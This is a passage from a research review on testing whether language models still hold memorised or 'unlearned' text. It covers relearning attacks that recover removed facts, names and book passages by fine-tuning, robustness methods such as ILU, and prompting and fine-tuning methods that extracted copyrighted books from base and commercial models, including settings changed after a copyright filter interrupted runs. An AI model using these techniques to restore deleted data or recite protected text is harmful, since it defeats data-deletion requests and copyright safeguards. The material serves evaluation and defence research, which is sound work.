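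An extraction test would also miss it, because Goel and colleagues measured what the models did with information in their prompts. An exposure control like the one Li and colleagues used would show no difference, since a model can repeat something from its prompt without earlier exposure to it.

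## Testing whether unlearned text can be brought back

Alignment and later training can hide memorised text as a side effect. In machine unlearning, developers deliberately try to remove specified content from a model while keeping its other abilities, perhaps because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. The surest way is to train a new model without the content, but this is very expensive, so most methods train the existing model a little further. Several groups of researchers have recovered some of the content by fine-tuning unlearned models on other data.

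Unlearning methods usually work with a forget set, which holds the content to remove, and a retain set, which stands for everything the model should keep. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the forget set, and α sets how strongly training protects the retain set. When α is zero, the method is called gradient ascent. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set.

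### Removed or only suppressed

A model can satisfy an unlearning objective without losing any information. If it has stopped giving an author's year of birth, the year may be gone from the weights, or the model may only have learned not to state it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if:

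$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Unlearning is complete when the weights contain no information about which answer was in the training data. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original weights would have been slightly different, and complete unlearning would erase that difference. This definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

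Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model. But if fine-tuning on data that neither contain nor imply the answer recovers it even once, the quantity isn't zero.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, show on a small scale how suppression can leave information behind. They trained Llama 2 7B on lists of first names that included "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in all 100 tests if it had appeared seven times in the original data, in 23% if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not broken the link between them, so making "Anthony" likely again also brought back "Mark".

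### Book titles and a Harry Potter passage

For a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on the whole benchmark, then used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 question–answer pairs about ten of the authors. They next fine-tuned the model on data that mentioned only one book by each author and tested whether it could name the others.

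One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When the researchers gave the first title and asked for another, the unlearned model output "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of fine-tuning on data that never mentioned *Le Petit Sultan*, it produced that title. After 48 steps, when it had begun to overfit, it produced "Promise by the River Algiers".

Success rates exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell as the unlearning went deeper. In one comparison, the unlearned model named a missing title in up to 40% of tests. A copy of Phi-1.5 trained only on the fine-tuning data scored 0%, so the titles cannot have come from those data. The copy is an imperfect match because it was not trained on the rest of TOFU either, but training on other invented authors would hardly help a model produce the title *Le Petit Sultan*.

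The same paper tests verbatim text. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B-Chat to memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on a description of Harry, Ron and Hermione written by GPT-4. When given the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages, the model produced continuations that overlapped with the originals much more than before the fine-tuning. The increase was especially large when the text had been unlearned with gradient ascent or with NPO, the method that ReGap had failed to reverse. Fine-tuning the original Llama model on the description alone did not raise the overlap score, which was 0.141 with the fine-tuning and 0.145 without it.

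In one of the published successes, the model completes a sentence with the right 18 words. This is less than half the usual 50-token minimum, and the prompt supplied the start of the sentence, but the comparison with the untrained model makes coincidence unlikely. In a failed attempt, the model continued with text from elsewhere in the eight paragraphs, which also suggests that the passage was still in its weights.

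### Why the test facts must be held out

Hu and colleagues needed their control because fine-tuning can teach a model the information it was supposed to have unlearned. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the opening years of ten village halls, and a tester asks it to choose each hall's year from four options. The model gets two right, about as many as it would by guessing. The tester then fine-tunes it on the correct years for five of the halls and asks about all ten again. The table shows plausible results for a model that still stores the years and for one that has lost them.

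| Model | Five halls in the tuning data | Five held-out halls | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still stores the years | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Has lost the years | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The second model rises from two to six in the last column because it has learned the five years it was given, and it is still guessing the rest. A tester who looked only at that column would wrongly conclude that its unlearning had failed. The held-out halls separate the two models, since guessing has only a 1 in 64 chance of getting at least four out of five right. The tester could then swap the two groups and repeat the test from the unlearned model, so that every hall is held out once.

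The held-out answers must also not follow from the tuning data. If the tuning data include the fact that the hall at Thorpe opened in 1931, a year after the one at Ashby, a model can work out Ashby's date without remembering it.

Some recent tests measure recovery on items that were also used for fine-tuning. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 40 of 400 removed items and measuring recovery on all 400. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tunes on the whole forget set. Such tests measure how easily a model relearns the content, which matters if an attacker already has it, but they cannot show whether any of it remained in the weights after unlearning.

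### Recovering dates from other dates

Deeb and Roger based their whole evaluation on held-out facts. One dataset contains questions about the years of major twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. They split each dataset into five groups of 157 questions, made the model unlearn all five, fine-tuned it on four and tested it on the fifth. The facts are independent, so fine-tuning on some, such as the year *Pac-Man* came out, does not teach the model others, such as the year Juan Carlos became king.

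They unlearned Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, with RMU and by training it on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions. Their measure is:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with all three methods, provided that unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. The rate slightly overstates recovery because a model can guess one answer in four correctly. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% due to guessing from both scores would lower the rate to 81%, which would still mean that most of the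 knowledge had survived.

The results differed for facts that the researchers had added themselves. They fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people, applied the unlearning methods and ran the same test. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to what complete removal would produce, since a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning.

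That 31.2% is above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best score. With so few questions, the best of many scores from guessing will usually be a few points above 25%.

A low recovery rate is convincing only if the test can detect hidden facts. To check this, the researchers taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those years by training only the second half. This left the first half unchanged, so the information must still have been there. Unlearning cut accuracy on the unlearned years from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test might still miss facts hidden separately, each in a different place in the model.

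The test is also sensitive to how researchers build the data. In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different years, and fine-tuning recovered the unlearned information. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer's question. When they made the names unique, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. They do not explain why a few repeated names had this effect.

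Facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, perhaps because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. The evidence comes from one dataset, but it is a reason for caution about TOFU and similar benchmarks, which use fine-tuning to add the content that is later unlearned. A method that works on facts about invented authors may fail on a news article that the model read in pretraining.

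### The retrained reference model

The standard for complete removal is a model trained from the start on everything except the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines successful unlearning as behaving like this retrained model. The retrained model may still answer some questions about the forget set correctly, by guessing or by inferring from related text. A tester should therefore fine-tune both models in the same way and compare the unlearned model with the retrained one as a control.

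The authors described in TOFU are invented and appear only in a short fine-tuning stage, so producing a retrained model takes little compute. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a retrained model, called "gold", in its tests of several unlearning methods. With stochastic gradient descent, a common way of updating the weights, no model recovered anything, including the gold model. With Adafactor, another update method, every model got worse at everything. Neither result shows what the unlearned models still contained, and without the gold model a tester might have mistaken the first for successful unlearning.

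A large commercial model hardly ever has a reference model retrained without the text. Deeb and Roger call it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining, and the filtering may be as hard as the training because partial copies of a text can survive it. A developer who had a retrained model could also release it and would not need unlearning. Researchers therefore use invented facts, or held-out facts that nobody could infer, in place of the reference.

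### Unlearning meant to survive fine-tuning

Customers routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes, so unlearning that fails under fine-tuning may fail by accident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent this with a method called invariant LLM unlearning (ILU). It adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss ℓᵤ:

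$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_u(\theta) + \lambda\left\lVert \nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;\, D)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2$$

D is a dataset unrelated to the forget set, here school maths problems, and w is a single number that rescales the model's output. The penalty is large if a small change in w would change the loss on these problems a lot. Minimising it moves the model to a point where training on maths would gain little from rescaling the output. Real fine-tuning can change every weight, so it was not obvious that such a simple penalty would help.

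They tested it on two models, one trained to memorise BBC news articles and the other the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on one of six unrelated tasks. The scores run from 0 to 100. "Verbatim" measures how closely the model's continuations match the original text, and "knowledge" measures how well it answers questions about the content. WinoGrande is a set of puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to.

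| Content and score | Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After maths | After WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim | NPO | 58.4 | 2.5 | 35.4 | 57.3 |
| News, verbatim | NPO with ILU | 58.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| News, knowledge | NPO | 63.9 | 40.8 | 52.7 | 65.0 |
| News, knowledge | NPO with ILU | 63.9 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| Books, knowledge | NPO | 59.4 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
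| Books, knowledge | NPO with ILU | 59.4 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 20.0 |

In the model unlearned with NPO alone, training on word puzzles almost completely restored recall of the news articles. But fine-tuning the same model on the sentiment of film reviews raised the verbatim score only to 3.6, so a tester who had tried only that task would have thought the articles were nearly gone.

ILU kept verbatim recall of the news at or near zero after all six tasks. It was less effective at suppressing knowledge of the books, which rose from 0 to between 14 and 31, depending on the task. After unlearning, the Harry Potter model also retained less of the knowledge it was supposed to keep, scoring 45.2 with ILU compared with 57.2 with NPO alone.

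ILU's resistance may come partly from the model learning less during fine-tuning. After training on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the news model unlearned with NPO alone scored 67.4% and the one with ILU scored 59.0%. On the other five tasks, the two models learned about equally well, so weaker learning cannot explain the whole benefit.

A verbatim score of exactly zero is also too low for a model that has never read the articles, because any fluent continuation shares some words with the original. Hu and colleagues' untrained Llama model, for example, scored 0.14 out of 1 on a similar measure. In sample outputs from another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ILU model answers prompts on the removed subject with strings of symbols, even after fine-tuning. This suggests a suppression that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks does not undo, but it does not show that the text is gone.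 When the researchers fine-tuned models on 60 examples from a forget set, ILU held up less well than a rival method designed for that situation.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that adding a training stage after unlearning reduced recovery when researchers fine-tuned the model on Alpaca's everyday instructions. The model also became better at learning to classify news, so a model can resist recovery without being hard to train. But a good score before fine-tuning does not predict resistance. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before fine-tuning allowed the most recovery after it.

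### Related, similar or mismatched data

Hu and colleagues thought that fine-tuning would bring back more unlearned text if the data were related to that text. In their test with first names, fine-tuning on lists of women's names restored "Anthony Mark" in 20% of cases, compared with 9% for gibberish. BLUR, a later benchmark, also ranked relearning data by topic, and data on closer topics worked better.

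Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the text matters more than its topic. BLUR's datasets differed in size, so a single pass through a larger one took more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of training on related topics disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored the original answers about as well as passages on Harry Potter did.

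Filler text probably didn't bring back much knowledge of Harry Potter. The score measured how many words the answers shared with the original model's answers. Unlearning can leave a model writing nonsense, and any training that made it fluent again would raise the score. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports a clear case of this with multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent had damaged one model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Fine-tuning raised that to 55% and raised accuracy on the removed subject by 17 points. The second rise is not evidence of hidden content, because the fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model.

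A test on TOFU is better evidence that form matters. Yoon and colleagues unlearned ten authors and then asked for their full names, given where and when they were born. One set of tuning data contained other questions about the same ten authors, while the other contained questions asking for different authors' full names. The second set restored more of the missing names with all three unlearning methods they tried. In one case, the first set restored none, even though it contained the authors' names and some of their birthplaces and so came close to revealing the answers.

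This fits Li and colleagues' result with shuffled names and e-mail addresses, although their model had not been through unlearning in that experiment. None of the relearning experiments described here fine-tuned an unlearned model on questions paired with answers to other questions, though a study elsewhere may have done so. The nearest substitutes in these experiments were gibberish and filler text, which contain neither real questions nor fluent answers.

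If form matters as much as Yoon and colleagues think, fine-tuning on mismatched trivia should restore unlearned facts in question-and-answer form better than it restores an unlearned news article. The trivia would have to be about subjects other than the removed facts. One of Deeb and Roger's methods for unlearning historical dates was to train the model on wrong answers about them, so more wrong answers about the removed facts would continue the unlearning instead of testing it.

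## What the experiments share, where they differ, and how to design the next one

Every experiment described so far trains a finished model a little further and compares its behaviour before and after. To test memorisation, the researchers also try, with varying success, to keep the target text out of the fine-tuning data and the prompts, so that only earlier training could have supplied it.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Access | Test prompts | What counted as success | Main controls | What the result supports |
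|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Everyday instructions with suitable answers | OpenAI's service, open weights | Prohibited requests | A reply with the top harmfulness score | Same model before fine-tuning | Refusals weakened; no evidence on memorisation |
| Nasr and colleagues | Web documents, or passages the model had already emitted | OpenAI's service, open weights | Short snippets, or openings of documents | 50 identical tokens | Model before fine-tuning; no credit for text in the fine-tuning data | The models had memorised web text they rarely emitted |
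| Ko and colleagues | Trivia questions with shuffled answers | Open weights | Random or optimised tokens | 50 tokens with up to 0, 5 or 10 differing | Model before fine-tuning; benign data | Fine-tuning raised extraction; the role of the mismatch is unclear |
| Liu and colleagues | Plot summaries with passages from other books | Fine-tuning services | Plot summaries of the target books | Runs of five words; long runs reported separately | Synthetic stories; outputs for the wrong book | The models had memorised the books with long runs |
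| Li and colleagues | A model's own guesses at e-mail addresses, or real records | Open weights | Names | The full address in the reply | Matched model without exposure to the targets | Earlier exposure contributed to recall |
| Hu and colleagues | Text related to the unlearned content | Open weights | Questions, or first halves of passages | The missing title, or overlap with the original | Model that never learned the content | Unlearning had left some content in place |
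| Deeb and Roger | Other facts from the unlearned set | Open weights | Multiple-choice questions on held-out facts | The right answer | Original model with the same fine-tuning | Most facts from pretraining survived unlearning |

Because the success rates are shares of different things, nobody can tell from them whether plot summaries recover more than shuffled trivia does.

### How much help the model gets

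Shuffled trivia gives a model very little help. The answers don't contain the target text or discuss its subject, and a string of random tokens doesn't point to any particular document. Training on ordinary web documents helps more because it shows the model that the task is to continue a text. Liu and colleagues trained their models on the same task they later tested, and each test prompt described what happened in the passage. Genuine records, such as the name-and-address pairs in Janus, show the model the exact format of the answer.

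Help makes a success less informative, because a model that never saw the target might also succeed. Suppose two models differ only in whether their earlier training included a text y, and both go through the same fine-tuning. If a model produces y in reply to a prompt x, the weight of evidence that it is the exposed one, in bits, is:

$$E(y) = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{exposed}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{unexposed}}(y \mid x)}$$

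If an exposed model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9 and an unexposed model gives each 0.5, the exposed model produces the passage about once in 200 tries and the unexposed model about once in 10¹⁵. A single success therefore gives about 42 bits of evidence of exposure. A correct e-mail address gives far less. After ReGap, GPT-2 Medium recovered 63% of the addresses it had seen, while the unexposed model guessed 13% of the same addresses, so one correct address gives about 2.3 bits, a ratio of about five to one. This is why Li and colleagues needed a matched model and 100 targets, whereas a few hundred consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale* are convincing without one.

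Detailed summaries also make a failure more informative. If a model gets 100 tries at each detailed summary of a novel and never reproduces more than 20 consecutive words, it probably hasn't memorised long stretches of that novel in a form that summaries can bring out. If random tokens fail to produce the novel, the tester learns almost nothing about whether the model memorised it, because the test didn't point to that book. Mismatched SFT is therefore better for showing that a model has memorised something than for ruling out that it has memorised a particular text.

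### Is fine-tuning needed?

Some aligned models emit memorised text without any fine-tuning. When Ko and colleagues gave the unmodified Llama 3-Instruct (70B) random tokens without a chat template, 1.2% of its outputs (six of 500) contained an exact match. The earlier fine-tuning method, with Pile documents as training data and Wikipedia snippets as prompts, reached 1.0% (five of 500), so it had no visible advantage over prompting the unmodified model with random tokens. Mismatched SFT reached 6.0%, a real improvement on both.

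Better questions can also draw out more text. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) turned each training passage into a question and had a small open model, Zephyr 7B, rewrite the question. In each of three rounds, Zephyr wrote 24 versions, and the researchers kept the one whose answer came closest to the passage, with a penalty for questions that gave away the wording. On 500-token samples of computer code, the aligned model Tulu-7B scored 0.247 when prompted with the true opening and 0.363 with the best question.

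The score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Two passages on the same subject can score fairly well without sharing any long unbroken run of words. Kassem and colleagues checked this with a set of books, some of which the model had trained on. The model scored 23.3 out of 100 on those books and 16.7 on the others. Most of the score therefore doesn't come from memorisation, though the 6.6-point difference may.

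They conclude that aligned models can reveal as much pretraining text as base models, or more. However, the base models received the openings of passages, or optimised versions of them, while the aligned models received refined questions. The result shows that the choice of prompt matters a lot, but not how the two kinds of model would compare on the same prompts.

Kassem and colleagues also tried refined questions on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Overlap with the original text rose from 10.2% with true openings to 23.6% with refined questions, without any change to the weights. Some of that overlap is probably ordinary prose about Harry, since unseen books scored 16.7 in their other experiment. The increase is still a reason to try better prompts on an unlearned model before fine-tuning it.

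### What base models have memorised

Base models offer a way to find out which texts a test ought to recover. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated its probability of producing exactly the next 50:

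$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta\left(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}\right)$$

Here z is the window and z_t is its token t. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They calculated the probability directly from the weights, so they did not have to generate thousands of outputs and look for a match.

Most models had memorised little of most books, with some large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The researchers generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. By contrast, extractable passages made up less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs suing Meta, in every model.

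The negative controls were convincing, with some exceptions. In a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the threshold. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, gave high probabilities to parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those parts were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which very likely appeared elsewhere in its training data. A match in a negative control can therefore be real memorisation from another source, so testers should read the matches before counting them as false positives.

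These are all base models, so their results are more useful as a positive control than as a baseline for chatbots. If the base Llama 3.1 70B has memorised *1984* and fine-tuning its aligned version brings back none of it, the fine-tuning method is weak. *Memorization* (2025), a study of books in the same model, comes close to this test. Extraction from the aligned version was close to noise for every book, but after fine-tuning on 500 or more samples, overlap with the original text rose noticeably for five of them. Fine-tuning the base version made little difference, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly removes an obstacle that alignment added.

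### Plain requests to commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* describes an even simpler method. In August and September 2025, researchers gave four commercial models the start of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with this plain request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not.

When the researchers kept asking for more, Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for $8.16. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, and the longest was 6,337 words. Gemini reproduced 76.8% for $2.44, but that figure also depends on settings the researchers changed after a filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted early runs. They also chose the settings that extracted the most from this book.

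The Harry Potter result is an exception. Most of the same study's experiments on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less, and Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*. The negative control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, and none of the four models could continue even its opening. All four models are now old, so the results do not show how current ones would respond.

Liu and colleagues, whose experiments use plot summaries, write that all three of their models refuse to produce long verbatim excerpts when asked directly. But one of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did continue books on request. Their full baseline covers only GPT-4o, though they say that preliminary tests of the other two models gave similar results. A model that writes original prose when given a plot summary might still recite the book when given its first line, so to show what fine-tuning adds, a tester should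 first ask the unmodified model to continue the same books. If a request costing a few dollars recovers a book, fine-tuning was not needed to show that the model had memorised it.

### A design that isolates the mismatch

No published experiment isolates the effect of the mismatch, since the benign data in Ko and colleagues' ablation may have differed in other ways too. A better experiment would make four training sets from one set of questions and answers. Two would keep each question with its own answer, and two would pair it with the answer to a different question. One set of each kind would use the chat template and the other would use raw text. Everything else, including the number of training steps, would stay the same.

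The tester then gives the same test prompts to all four fine-tuned models and to the untouched one, with and without the template. Here is one set of invented results for prompts without the template, where the untouched model has an extraction rate of 1.2%:

| Format of training data | Own answers | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Chat template | 1.4% | 1.6% |

To find the effect of shuffling, we subtract within each row:

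$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = 5.4 - 3.6 = 1.8, \qquad \Delta_{\text{chat}} = 1.6 - 1.4 = 0.2$$

In this case, training on raw text raises the rate from 1.2% to 3.6% even with the right answers, and shuffling adds another 1.8 percentage points. When the training data use the template, shuffling adds hardly anything. A tester who compared only the untouched model with the one trained on shuffled raw text would see a rise of 4.2 points and might attribute all of it to the mismatch, although more than half came from training on raw text.

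Barbero and colleagues found that test prompts with the template can draw out text from the alignment stage. The tester therefore needs a model, such as OLMo 2, whose developer has published both its pretraining and its alignment data.

Shuffled answers also raise the training loss, so they will probably change the model more than matched answers do in the same number of steps. If the model then reveals more memorised text, the cause might be the size of the change rather than the mismatch. To separate the two, the tester could save each model at several points in training and compare versions whose predictions on ordinary text have the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's.

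Random tokens would do as prompts, because optimised snippets had no clear advantage on Llama 2-Chat and optimising one for high entropy can take 200 steps with 256 candidates each, or about 51,000 evaluations. The tester could also calculate the probabilities of passages that the base model is known to have memorised in each fine-tuned model, as Cooper and colleagues did. This can detect changes that counting matches in generated outputs would miss. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a passage from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, a tester who generates 500 outputs before fine-tuning and 500 after will probably see no match in either set. Fine-tuning may also make ordinary prose more probable, so the tester should measure the change in probability on comparable passages that the model has never seen.

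The negative control needs only a second search of the same outputs, against pages written after the model's training ended. An exposure control is much harder to arrange, but a group that trains its own models could divide 1,000 unpublished documents at random into two halves and pretrain one model with each half mixed into otherwise identical data. After the same alignment and fine-tuning, each model would serve as the control for the other's documents. The documents should be added during pretraining, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added later are easier to remove.

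The tester should score refusals, coherence and extraction separately, partly because refusals can distort the extraction rate. Kassem and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined 26% of plain requests to continue passages from Harry Potter, and GPT-4 declined 14%. A refusal contains no match, so a model that refuses more often looks as if it has memorised less. Reporting the extraction rate for all outputs and for non-refusals would show how much of the difference between models comes from refusals.

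### What each pattern would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Matched and shuffled answers raise extraction equally | Further training or the style of the answers is responsible, and the mismatch is unnecessary |
| Shuffled answers raise it more in both formats, even after equally large changes to the model | The mismatch itself helps |
| Only the models trained on raw text improve | The missing template is responsible |
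| Shuffled answers help only with raw text | The mismatch works in combination with the format |
| No model improves, and passages known to be in the base model do not return | The method is too weak to show anything about memorisation |
| No model improves on random prompts, but known passages return when prompted with their openings | Fine-tuning restores recall, but random prompts rarely reach memorised text |
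| Matches with newly written pages rise as much as matches with old ones | Much of the increase is standard wording or chance |
| Exposed and unexposed models improve equally | Fine-tuning taught the content or improved guessing |
| Extraction rises and refusals do not change | The two behaviours are separate, and "weakened alignment" is a misleading description |
| Refusals, coherence and extraction all fall | The fine-tuning has damaged the model |

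Several of these patterns could occur together. For example, if both kinds of answer raise extraction but shuffled ones raise it more, further training and mismatch both contribute. With an exposure control, the tester can subtract the gain that does not depend on memorisation. If extraction rises from 1% to 6% in an exposed model and from 0.5% to 2% in an otherwise identical unexposed model, then 3.5 of the exposed model's 5 percentage points of gain depend on having seen the documents.

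### How many outputs

With rates this low, 500 outputs per condition are too few to detect modest differences. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the two rates really differ by the expected amount, the experiment has an 80% chance of a result with p below 0.05. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs needed in each condition is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

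The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

On Llama 2-Chat, Ko and colleagues found exact matches in 1.4% of outputs after benign fine-tuning on Pile documents and 3.0% after mismatched fine-tuning. The bracket is then 0.0429 and the squared difference is 0.000256, so n is about 1,300. When they allowed up to five mismatches, the rates were 3.6% and 5.4%. The bracket is then 0.0858 and the squared difference is 0.000324, so n is about 2,100. With 500 outputs per condition, the chance of detecting the first difference was only about 41%, and the chance of detecting the second was about 28%.

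Detecting the gap in exact matches between benign and mismatched data, 0.7% against 3.0%, would take only about 540 outputs per condition. But the 0.7% is uncertain, and it would be safer to plan a new study around the smaller gap. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true rates are 3.6% and 5.4%, an experiment with 500 outputs per condition reaches significance only when the observed gap is at least about 2.6 points, well above the true gap of 1.8 points.

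Testing whether the effect of shuffling depends on the format takes more outputs, because it compares two differences. With the invented rates in the table above, the shuffling effects differ by 1.6 points, and detecting this difference would take about 3,500 outputs in each of the four conditions.

More outputs from a single fine-tuned model can't make up for having only one training run. Suppose the true extraction rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, because of the shuffle and the order of the examples. With one run per condition, this adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to the difference between conditions, however many outputs the tester generates. The gap the experiment is meant to detect is only 1.8 points. With 20 runs per condition, about 2,700 outputs per condition, or 137 per run, would be enough for 80% power. Fine-tuning each model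 20 times takes more compute, but each run is only 100 training steps, which is little compared with most of the experiments in the table of studies.

A count of zero also needs an interval. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no matches in 500 independent outputs is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. We can find the highest rate that would still produce a zero one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

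Zero matches in 500 outputs are compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%. For n outputs the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 outputs without a match. Ko and colleagues got no matches from any of their aligned models when they asked the models to repeat a word forever. For Llama 2-Chat, the true rate with those prompts could still be half of the 1.2% that random tokens produced. The limit applies only to the match rate for the model and kind of prompt tested, not to how much the model has memorised.

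### What a report should state

Much of the dispute about Liu and colleagues' paper could have been avoided with fuller reporting. To let others judge the result, a report on a fine-tuning test should give at least the following:

- The tester's access, including whether the provider or the tester ran the training and whether the prompts used a chat template.
- The cost of fine-tuning and of generating the outputs, listed separately.
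- The collections searched for matches, their dates, and whether they include the model's real training data. The report should also say whether the search excluded text from the fine-tuning data.
- The minimum match length, the number of differences allowed and the unit. Cooper points out that the "words" in Liu and colleagues' metric are pieces that a program splits at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two. A full distribution of match lengths is better than one threshold.
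- The number of prompts, outputs per prompt, training runs and distinct passages matched, with intervals for every rate.
- How repeated phrases count. In Liu and colleagues' metric, if a phrase occurs six times in a book and a model writes it once, all six places count as covered.
- The full contents of the prompts, including any system prompt, and how much of the target's wording they contain.

Cooper also asks researchers to disclose their funding and any conflicts of interest, because a growing share of work on memorisation comes from people with a stake in copyright lawsuits.
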